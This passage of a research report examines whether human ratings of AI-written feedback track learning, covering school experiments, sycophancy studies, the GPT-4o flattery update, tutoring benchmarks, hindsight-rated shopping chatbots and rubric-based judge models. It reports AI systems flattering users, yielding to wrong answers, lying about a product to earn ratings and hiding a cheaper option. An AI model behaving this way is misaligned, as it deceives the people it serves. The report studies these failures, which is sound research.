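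Ratings may still contain some information about learning. Even after the strictest correction that Uttl and colleagues applied to Cohen's data, the correlation between overall instructor ratings and exam results was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42. Exam averages also depend heavily on which students happen to be in a section, and this noise pushes correlations towards zero, so studies could easily miss a modest real link. But a correlation of 0.27 means ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in exam results between sections.

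All of these studies measured learning at the end of the course. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) also measured how students did in later courses. It used records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in compulsory courses and gives every section the same exam. Students must also take more advanced courses in the same subjects. Professors whose students did well in the first course tended to get higher ratings, but those students tended to do worse in later courses. In this report's terms, higher ratings went with better performance but less learning. The results come from one unusual institution, but they suggest that even a solid correlation between ratings and end-of-course exam scores would not show that ratings track what students retain.

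Ratings of a single message could be more accurate than ratings of a course. Students rate a course after months of work, when they know most of their marks, and their ratings may reflect the instructor's accent, the hour of the class or resentment at having to take it. Someone rating a single comment has fewer irrelevant things to react to, and if they choose between two comments on the same answer, their general mood and generosity cancel out. But a student who has just read a comment has had no chance to use it, whereas a student at the end of a course has at least tried some problems without the teacher. A developer can't determine from research on course ratings which of these differences matters more.

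### A school experiment with GPT-4

AI tutors bring the comparison closer to feedback from a chatbot. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested two of them at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students aged roughly 14 to 17. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or computers. Only the help available during practice differed between classes:

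- **The control group** had textbooks and course notes.
- **The GPT Base group** also had a simple chat window, much like ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4.
- **The GPT Tutor group** had the same chat window and model, but with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The instructions also included the correct answer and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

In the table of results, the scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each tool. The last column shows how much exam time students said they would give up to have AI help in the exam, compared with the control group.

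| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | Exam time they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% | – |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% | 2.2 minutes more |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% | 3.7 minutes more |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the control group. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, a difference of about 5 marks out of 100 or 0.19 standard deviations. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group. A developer who rewarded practice scores would have preferred both AI tools to a textbook, although neither improved exam results.

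Students using GPT Base usually asked for the answer or pasted in the question. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores on the matching exam questions. Bastani and colleagues think that many students simply copied the answers, because a wrong method should have carried over into the exam if students had been studying the solutions. Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, which would raise practice scores further but probably wouldn't stop students from copying.

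At the end of each exam, students answered questions about how they had done. The GPT Base group got lower marks than the control group but did not think they had learned less or done worse. The GPT Tutor group got about the same marks as the control group but thought they had done better, and they also rated the practice session as more useful. Both tools raised scores while students had access to them, so it was reasonable to want AI help in the exam, and the last column is weak evidence of what students believed they had learned.

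If the school had used these opinions to choose between the two AI tools, it would have picked GPT Tutor, which also led to better exam results. The opinions were misleading only when an AI tool was compared with a textbook. Students may have preferred GPT Tutor for its accuracy, because it had the correct answers while GPT Base was wrong about half the time. So although GPT Tutor left more of the work to students, the result isn't clear evidence that people don't mind effort. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a title that puts more emphasis on the difference between the tools.

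The exam came directly after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the harm lasted. Students also gave opinions on whole sessions rather than ratings of individual replies.

### Ratings of AI-written comments

*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to rating individual comments. It analysed more than 2,600 lessons completed by 885 college students who were learning to tutor. In each lesson, the trainee read about a situation, such as a pupil making a mistake in a sum, and wrote what they would say. One trainee wrote, "Aaron, I see you made a mistake in the first step". The AI feedback advised against mentioning the mistake so directly and suggested "Let's take a closer look together at the first step". All the trainees, including those with no access to the AI, later saw recommended answers, and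 the lesson ended with a test on a similar situation.

The system offered AI feedback in some lessons and not in others, mostly at random. Trainees offered the feedback used it in 568 of 1,671 lessons. They rated it after 332 of those, and 94% of the ratings were "helpful". But the offer had no significant effect on test scores (estimated at −0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.01).

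The more optimistic title is based on a different comparison, between trainees who received AI feedback and those who did not. Those who received it scored 0.10 standard deviations higher, but people who ask for feedback may already be keener or more able. Thomas and colleagues tried to correct for this by using trainees' behaviour in the lessons to predict who would have asked. After the correction, two of the seven lessons showed significant gains, of 0.33 and 0.28, and the estimates for the other five ranged from −0.15 to 0.20. The correction can only account for differences that the system recorded, so the random comparison is better evidence about whether the offer helped.

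Even if the feedback did help in some lessons, the ratings were of little use for training, because 94% of them were the same and a developer could hardly use them to tell which comments worked better than others. The raters were also volunteers who had chosen to read the feedback, so the trainees least likely to approve of it may never have rated it. Asking people to choose between two comments would at least force them to express a preference.

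Some other studies that Thomas and colleagues describe found improvements in both approval and results. Kinder and colleagues found that trainee teachers wrote better texts after feedback from ChatGPT than after fixed feedback from experts, and also rated it as more useful and interesting. In a trial by Meyer and colleagues, secondary-school students who got AI feedback on their English essays revised them better and felt more motivated than students who got none. Both studies assessed writing that students produced with the help of the feedback, so they measured performance rather than learning.

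The online experiment described earlier found that people learned equally from AI and educator feedback but rated the AI feedback higher. Adak and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a tutor run by two AI agents engaged students more than reading did, but students did not learn significantly more in the short term. None of these studies found that people learned least from the AI comments they liked best. But none measured how ratings and learning correlate across different comments on the same piece of work, which is the correlation that matters most for training.

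### What a weak correlation is worth

A simple calculation shows why that correlation matters. Suppose a model writes 16 comments on a student's answer, and a developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Give each comment a rating and a learning value, meaning how much a typical student would learn from it, and measure both in standard deviations from the average comment. If the two follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, a comment with a rating of *z* has an expected learning value of *r* × *z*. The expected gain from keeping the top-rated of *n* comments is then

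$$\text{expected gain in learning} = r \times m_n$$

where *m*ₙ is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve. For 16 draws it is about 1.77. With *r* = 0.2, choosing by ratings gains 0.35 standard deviations of learning compared with picking a comment at random. With *r* = −0.2, it loses the same amount.

| Comments to choose from | Average top rating (*m*ₙ) | Gain if *r* = 0.2 | Loss if *r* = −0.2 |
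|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Inaccurate ratings can still be useful if they correlate positively with learning. If the correlation is negative, choosing the top-rated comment from a larger set means people learn less. A developer who looked only at ratings could not tell which was true, because the average top rating would be the same in both cases.

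The gain of 0.35 is measured in standard deviations of learning value among the 16 comments, so it can't be compared directly with the meta-analyses' *d*, which is measured in standard deviations of students' scores. If comments on the same answer differ in their effects by only a tenth as much as students differ in their scores, choosing the top-rated comment raises the average student's score by 0.035 standard deviations. That would be hard to detect in a single class, but it could add up over thousands of comments.

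The calculation also assumes that the 16 comments are independent draws. If a model writes 16 near-copies, there is much less to choose from. More doubtfully, it assumes that the correlation between approval and learning is the same at every level of approval. Among ordinary comments, people may well prefer clear and correct ones, which also teach more, but the most popular comments may be those that flatter the reader or give the answer away. Choosing the top-rated of 4 comments could then improve learning, while choosing the top-rated of 64 could harm it. Training on ratings is more likely to cause this harm than choosing among comments the model already writes, because training can push the model further toward high ratings.

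The correlation will also depend on how the comments differ. If some contain errors that students can spot, ratings will probably favour the better comments. If all are correct but some leave more of the work to the student, the physics experiment suggests that ratings could favour the worse ones. As models make fewer mistakes, more of the remaining differences may be in how much work the comments leave to the student, and ratings could go from being a reasonable guide to learning to being a poor one.

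Measuring the correlation directly would require many students. To estimate the average test score after each of 16 comments with a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, a researcher would need about 400 students per comment, or 6,400 for one homework question. That error is still fairly large if the comments really differ by only 0.1 standard deviations. A correlation calculated from just 16 comments would also be very uncertain, so the researcher would have to repeat the test with many more questions.

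## Experiments with models trained on immediate ratings and on later ones

Sycophancy is the best-documented risk of training on ratings without knowing how they correlate with learning. Sharma and colleagues linked it to ratings in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They showed that several commercial assistants gave wrong answers when a user suggested them, and doubted correct answers when a user did. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they also found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched their own views.

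### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference for agreement can become a large change in behaviour. In an idealised version of RLHF, training reweights every response the model might give according to its score *r*:

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r}$$

Here *β* measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the student who answered £28 says they are sure of it, and that before training a model would agree 20% of the time and correct them 80% of the time. If agreeing scores one point more than correcting, training raises the rate of agreement to 40% with *β* = 1, 65% with *β* = 2 and 93% with *β* = 4, although the raters' bias is the same in all three cases.

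The starting point matters as well. A model that almost never accepts a wrong answer gives training very little to amplify.

Average scores can be misleading when training optimizes strongly for the score. Corrections might score higher than agreement on average, while a few agreeable responses score extremely high. Light training would then reduce sycophancy, but stronger training would increase it. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar result for picking the top-scored of *N* responses, so picking the top-scored of 4 comments could help students even if picking from 64 harmed them. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and these gaps changed the models' behaviour in every set-up tested.

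### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

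The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new signal from users' thumbs ratings probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift the ratings caused.

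The account is clearer about why OpenAI failed to catch the problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' reactions. It had used people's approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check was unlikely to catch a fault that people liked.

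OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That might help with flattery that people tire of, but a student who never discovers that a comment misled them could stay satisfied for years.

### Sycophancy from other sources

Most sycophancy may not come from ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of their training. They used three tests to measure how often a model dropped a correct answer when challenged, agreed with a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image when giving personal advice.

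Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Models first learn to imitate example answers, and after that stage their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A later stage had a larger effect in one case. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during training on verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct. Replacing ratings with an objective measure of success may therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

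The study doesn't rule out ratings as a partial cause of sycophancy. Larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so people's approval may have shaped those answers. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred responses in all three models' training data leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, as measured by patterns of activity inside the models. The largest of the three models had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

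Ratings give developers little reason to remove sycophancy, wherever it starts. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the version told to put accuracy first and 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. People were about as satisfied with a version told to agree with them as with the ordinary one. In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for false answers. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the version told to agree 9%. The instructions changed the models' tone as well as how often they agreed, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement.

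The same researchers tested feedback on arguments, maths work and poems. The ordinary version's comments became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that were not ties when the user said they really liked the piece, and in 80% when the user said they had written it. The work was identical each time, so the extra praise gave the user no information about its quality.

In a second study, 198 other people drafted two emails and revised them with comments from one of the four versions. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ detectably between versions. The tasks were short and easy, and people had the comments while doing them, so the study can't show whether softer comments teach people less.

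### When a student suggests an answer

Students often ask for help by offering a guess. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, measured how much the guess changes the reply, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Each model answered every question five times, once with no hint and once in each of these conditions:

- The student suggests the correct answer ("Is it B?").
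- The student suggests a wrong answer.
- The student is torn between the correct answer and a wrong one.
- The student is torn between two wrong answers.

With no hint, the models answered between 68% and 84% of the questions correctly. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gained up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the correct answer and lost up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the gap between the best and worst conditions was about 8 points. GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o but switched more often to an answer the student had mentioned (6.2% of cases, compared with 4.4%).

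In one example, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option, B, a probability of 64% and option C a probability of 21% when there was no hint. When the student asked about C, the probability of C rose to 99%.

Arvin points out that this favours students who already know the material. Someone who suspects the right answer gets a more accurate reply, while someone with a misconception is more likely to have it confirmed. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary tutoring, because the models had to reply with a single letter and could not work through the problem. A model that first calculated 10% of £32 would probably be harder to sway.

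### When a student argues with the correction

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that measures how often a tutor corrects a mistake and then backs down. It contains 360 misconceptions from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each dialogue, a scripted student states the misconception, the model replies, the student pushes back, and the model gives a second reply, which is the only one that counts.

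The student applies one of three kinds of pressure. For the shirt question, they might look like this:

- **Authority:** "My notes say you add the percentages together."
- **Saving face:** "Please don't tell me I'm wrong again."
- **A change of context:** "Log returns in finance add up, so 20% and 10% make 30%."

The last of these wrongly treats shop discounts as logarithmic returns, which do add up. Each kind of pressure also comes at three levels of confidence, which makes nine versions of each misconception and 3,240 dialogues in total. Kasneci and Kasneci used 30% of the misconceptions to develop the test and the rest to score two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

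Both models endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their second replies, but they gave way to different kinds of pressure:

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Saving face | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| A change of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The student's confidence had little effect on GPT-5.2. Claude gave way to a change of context most often when the student sounded unsure, in 27% of cases.

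The true rates could be higher. The same two models also judged the replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-5.2 found none of its own replies sycophantic. The researchers judged the reply sycophantic in 520 of the 530 disagreements. They also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and found 10 more failures. If both models missed failures at that rate throughout, the overall figure would be nearer 23% than 14%, although 98 replies are too few for a precise estimate. On the other hand, the researchers had designed the benchmark themselves, and whether a reply is a gentle correction or a retreat is partly a matter of opinion.

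Models differ widely in more recent tests. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Each model attempted 200 problems and then checked students' work on them. When the work contained an error and the student only asked whether it was correct, every model caught at least 90% of the errors. In another condition, the work was correct, but the student insisted it was wrong and said their friends, their professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. Counting only problems that a model had solved, the best model rejected the correct work 1.6% of the time and the worst 50%.

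That range shows that current training does not always produce sycophancy. The range may also overstate the problem, because an answer key is good evidence and a careful human tutor might hesitate too. Apostolakis and colleagues did not ask the models about the same correct work in neutral words, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

Outside tutoring, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports higher rates for models that handle both images and text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a user's wrong answer 40% of the time after one message and 51% of the time over several. Stating the wrong answer distorted the models' reasoning more than appealing to an authority did, so a student may not need to argue very hard to get a model to accept a mistake.

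People can end up with worse answers when an AI repeats their mistakes. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) asked 60 adults to rank items by their usefulness for survival, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. For each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking, GPT-4o's advice contained about 0.26 more wrong items. The more of a person's mistakes the advice repeated, the worse their final ranking was. Teaching people about sycophancy did not stop GPT-4o from repeating their mistakes, though GPT-4o became less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as they had. These are correlations, and people who started with poor rankings may also have asked less useful questions.

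### Rating advice after acting on it

All the ratings discussed so far in this section came before anyone could see how the advice turned out. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues instead collect a rating only after the person has acted on the advice and seen a result. Waiting for real results would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them.

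They developed the method with a shopping chatbot. Each simulated shop sells three versions of a product, such as a television, and the customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of every product's features, but the customer has to ask. Training then works as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. In each shop, the customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
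3. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer decides which shop gave better service, knowing how both visits turned out.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to respond as the preferred one did.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of each chatbot, one with this step and one without it, on 10,000 comparisons each. The chatbots were small models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the customer and served as the world model.

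The argument for the method depends on distinguishing two ways to value advice. Its **foresight value** is how well the person expects things to go, given what they believe after the conversation. Its **hindsight value** is how well things will go according to the world model, given what the person does next. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the person's beliefs, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the person does, because the chatbot's claims are not an input to the world model.

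Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. A suitable purchase counts as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that the cheapest television has 8K and the customer buys it, 95% sure that the claim is true, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 and the hindsight value is −1. Immediate ratings would therefore reward the lie, while ratings given after the customer had unpacked the television would penalize it.

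The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Its mistakes add noise, but the chatbot can't steer them in its own favour. When Liang and colleagues tested this by using the small chatbot's own model to simulate the results, most of the benefit remained.

The experiments measured outcomes by true utility, which is 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77. Llama 2 trained on immediate ratings received almost perfect ratings from simulated customers, 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. When trained on later ratings, it received a lower rating of 0.41, but true utility was 0.18.

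### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used the version trained on immediate ratings, and half used the RLHS version. Everyone rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

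| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots equally good. The later ratings differed by more than a point, or about 0.8 standard deviations, and true utility differed by about as many standard deviations. Immediate ratings were significantly related to true utility for the RLHS chatbot but not for the other one.

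These are large differences, and real people supplied the ratings and made the choices. Training, however, used simulated customers instead of people. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customers' preferences with people's in ten scenarios, and the simulated customer chose the same shop as the majority of people every time. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of around 70%.

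A chatbot trained on later ratings could also mislead people. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. An RLHS chatbot recommended a $950 model and said it was the only suitable one, though another suitable model cost $770. The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, because a person who learns only how their own choice turned out can't penalise a chatbot for hiding a better option.

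### From televisions to homework

A teacher could copy the procedure quite closely. A student reads a comment on the shirt question, takes a quiz a week later that includes the £60 coat, sees the mark, and then rates the comment. Praise that left the student confident but still wrong would lose some of its appeal once the student saw that £33 was the wrong answer for the coat. The rating would come from the student the comment was meant to help, and would reflect a quiz result that didn't exist when the student first read the comment.

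The student would still find it much harder to judge the comment than the shopper did to judge the advice. A shopper who wanted an 8K television can easily check whether they got one. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on the quiz can't tell what they would have scored after a different comment, and most of the mark reflects what they already knew and how hard the quiz was. The simulated customers could compare two shops because they visited both, but a student can't try two comments on the same mistake.

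Students may also fail to notice that they have learned less. In the Turkish school experiment, students in the GPT Base group did not notice that their scores had dropped, even though they had just sat the exam. They had not yet seen their marks, but students in the lecture group of the flipped-class course could check theirs and still misjudged their results. By contrast, Liang and colleagues told shoppers the one fact that mattered, whether the product met their requirement.

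A teacher could supply the missing comparison by telling students how others who made the same mistake scored after different comments. But anyone with those scores can already see which comment worked best and reward it directly. Ratings would still be useful for finding out things other than how much students learned, such as whether they wanted a lesson at all or thought the extra effort was worthwhile.

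Ratings of what people learn may also have to wait longer than ratings of a purchase. A shopper discovers a television's resolution on the day it arrives, but a grasp of percentages may matter most in next year's maths course. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error in a later rating shrinks by a constant factor with each further step of consequences people see before giving it. If each week's benefits count for 90% as much as the previous week's, a rating after one week could miss up to 81% of the total value, and a rating after 20 weeks up to 11%.

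Simulating the results would avoid the wait, but it would weaken the argument for RLHS. In the shop, the world model can work out what happens from the customer's purchase and the table of features, without reading what the chatbot said. But a comment on homework causes the learning, so a model simulating the student has to read it. The tutor could then earn rewards for comments that teach the simulated student but not real ones.

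## Rubrics and judge models built from feedback research

A developer can score the comment itself instead of simulating a student. The usual method is a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the comment identifies the mistake. A judge model, a language model that scores another model's output, reads the student's work and the comment and answers a question for each criterion. This method is fast enough to score every comment a model writes during training, and the criteria can come directly from education research.

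### Turning a finding into a question

One finding is that feedback is most useful when it corrects a misunderstanding. The student who answered £28 misunderstood which amount the second percentage applies to. A judge can't observe a misunderstanding, so a rubric criterion based on this finding has to use something visible in the text, such as whether the comment identifies the step that went wrong. The judge gives the comment 1 point if it has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.

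Each stage loses information. The finding describes what tends to happen across many students, so it may not hold for this one. Naming the step instead of the misunderstanding leaves out the reason for the mistake, since another student might get the same step wrong through carelessness. A yes-or-no answer then gives a vague mention of the step the same credit as a precise diagnosis.

Other findings lose different things:

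| Finding | Visible feature | Question for the judge | What the question misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback is most useful for correcting a misunderstanding | The comment identifies the step that went wrong | Does it identify the right step? | Why the student went wrong there |
| Informative comments go with larger gains than rewards do | It mentions details of this student's work | Does it refer to specific parts of this answer? | Whether the details are useful |
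| Comments on method seem to help most with deep understanding | It suggests something to do | Is it clear what to do next? | Whether the student can do it, and whether it helps |
| Praise and threats to self-esteem go with small gains | It contains no remarks about the student's ability | Is every remark about the work? | What the student thinks about while reading |
| Students who could copy answers in practice did worse in the exam | The final answer is absent | Does it leave the answer for the student to find? | Whether the student needs to see the answer |

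The evidence on answer leakage is the most mixed. The last row is based on the Turkish school experiment, but in Kluger and DeNisi's data, feedback that gave the correct solution had a larger average effect than feedback that didn't. Timing could explain the difference. Feedback follows an attempt, whereas many of the students in Turkey asked for the answer instead of attempting the problem. A judge that only checks whether the answer appears in the comment will not detect whether the student tried first.

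Researchers also use such features to describe comments. Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, analysed what seven language models wrote about lesson plans by trainee teachers. Their categories include appreciation, recognition of progress, criticism, suggestions and questions. Agostini and Picasso link appreciation to Hattie and Timperley's category of feedback about the self, and note that it carries little information. But these categories record only the kind of remark, so a good suggestion and a bad one count the same.

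### Scoring four replies

The student who answered £28 could get praise for having a good head for numbers, the full solution, or a pointer asking what the shirt cost just before the second cut. Here is a fourth reply:

- "The mistake is in your second step, where you took off 10%. Work out that 10% again, subtract it and check your new answer."

| Criterion | Praise | Full solution | Pointer | Fourth reply |
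|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the right step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refers to specific parts of the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the next step clear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comments only on the work | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the answer to find | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **5** | **5** |

The fourth reply gets full marks and is accurate, but it identifies the wrong step without addressing the misunderstanding. A student who thinks the 10% comes off £40 will work out £4 again, subtract it from £32 and write £28 again. A model could learn to write comments like this for any sum, because they require only finding the wrong line and telling the student to redo it.

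A developer could add a sixth question about whether the comment addresses the misunderstanding. The model might then write, "You used the wrong base for the second percentage. Redo that step with the correct base." The diagnosis is accurate, but it would help only someone who knows what "base" means here. Whether a comment teaches anything depends partly on the reader, so no list of questions about the text can determine it.

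The praise and the full solution each score 1 point, although only the full solution contains any mathematics. Weighting the criteria can break such ties. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) scored replies on eight criteria, with weights from 1 for locating the mistake, guidance and coherence down to 0.05 for tone. On a reasonable reading of their criteria, the full solution would get about 2.9 out of 4.55 and the praise about 1.6. The pointer and the fourth reply would still get nearly full marks.

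Weights can also produce a ranking that people disagree with. In one of Petukhova and Kochmar's examples, a student calculates 6 times 9 + 2 and gets 99. A reply that explained the order of operations scored the full 4.55. Another reply, "Great try! What was your first step?", scored 3.30 because it did not say where the mistake was. People preferred the second reply because it got the student to recheck their own work.

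### Two ways of putting teaching into the reward

Teaching needs its own rubric because a model that always calculates a discount correctly may only be good at giving answers. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) built *MathTutorBench*, a set of tests for maths tutors, and found that skill at solving problems does not readily become skill at teaching. The two skills seemed to trade off, depending on how far a developer had specialised the model for tutoring.

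*LearnLM* (2024) describes how a team at Google trained a version of its Gemini model to teach. The team had concluded that nobody could define ideal tutoring for every age, subject and culture, so it began each training conversation with instructions a teacher might write, such as not to reveal the answer, instead of training the model on one fixed rubric. Raters labelled the model's replies by how well they followed the instructions, and the team used those labels for RLHF. The team found this much more effective than only training the model to imitate example conversations. It also mixed its data into Gemini's ordinary training, and some of the improvements reached Gemini 2.0.

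The team did use a rubric to test the result. Experts rated conversations on 29 statements, covering topics such as how much the student had to take in at once, how actively the student took part and whether the tutor adapted. Two of the statements are that the tutor "does not give away answers too quickly" and that it "does not withhold information unproductively". To apply both, a rater has to judge when a student has tried for long enough, which a simple check for leaked answers leaves out.

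Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, put a rubric directly into the reward. Their tutor discusses maths problems with a simulated student, and a judge model scores each whole conversation on eight dimensions:

- accuracy
- control of answer leakage
- completeness
- how much the student has to take in at once
- guidance through questions
- getting the student to reflect on their reasoning
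- adapting to the student
- emotional support

Training then works as follows:

1. The tutor has eight conversations about the same problem with the same simulated student.
2. The judge scores each conversation. If the tutor did not finish the job, a "gate" sets every score to zero, so good questions that lead nowhere earn nothing.
3. The method rounds each dimension's score to one of five levels, which stops tiny differences from steering the training.
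4. For each dimension, it scores each conversation relative to the group, as GRPO does.
5. It averages the results across the eight dimensions and makes the better conversations more likely.

Comparing each dimension separately matters because some scores vary much more than others. If the method averaged the raw scores, a dimension that ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 would outweigh one that ranged from 0.5 to 0.7.

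LearnLM and PEARL define good teaching differently. LearnLM's reward depends on what a teacher has asked for, so a teacher who wants worked solutions can get them. PEARL's reward favours one style, leading the student with questions, although its judge can accept a direct explanation if the student is stuck.

### How often judges agree with people

Researchers check judge models against human raters, who often disagree with each other. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), an earlier report from the LearnLM project, raters scored a tutor's individual replies on a teaching rubric. Their agreement was 0.359 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model trained on such scores would learn from labels that another group of raters might well have reversed.

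Kappa, written κ, is a similar measure:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If two people choosing the better of two comments agree 82% of the time, and would agree 50% of the time by guessing, κ is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.64.

Judge models have been tested on different kinds of material. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, used GPT-4.1 to score comments on students' code. *MMTutorBench* (2025) evaluates help with maths problems that include images. Petukhova and Kochmar asked four people with degrees in computer science or language processing to choose between replies to maths mistakes, then trained a small reward model and tested it on those choices. They also describe the BEA 2025 shared task, a competition in which more than 50 teams built systems to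 judge whether tutors, in each reply, had noticed the mistake, located it, given guidance and made the next step clear.

| Judge | What it judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Best systems in the BEA 2025 task | Four features of a tutor's reply | Macro F1 from 58.3 (guidance) to 71.8 (noticing the mistake) |
| GPT-4.1, in the study by Niousha and colleagues | Eight features of comments on code | κ = 0.65 with one person and 0.44 with another |
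| The judge in *MMTutorBench* | Overall quality of help | *r* = 0.725 |
| Three general models tested by Petukhova and Kochmar | The better of two replies | 58% to 66% |
| The reward model of Petukhova and Kochmar | The better of two replies | 74% |
| The judge of Chang and colleagues | The better of two conversations | 82.0% |

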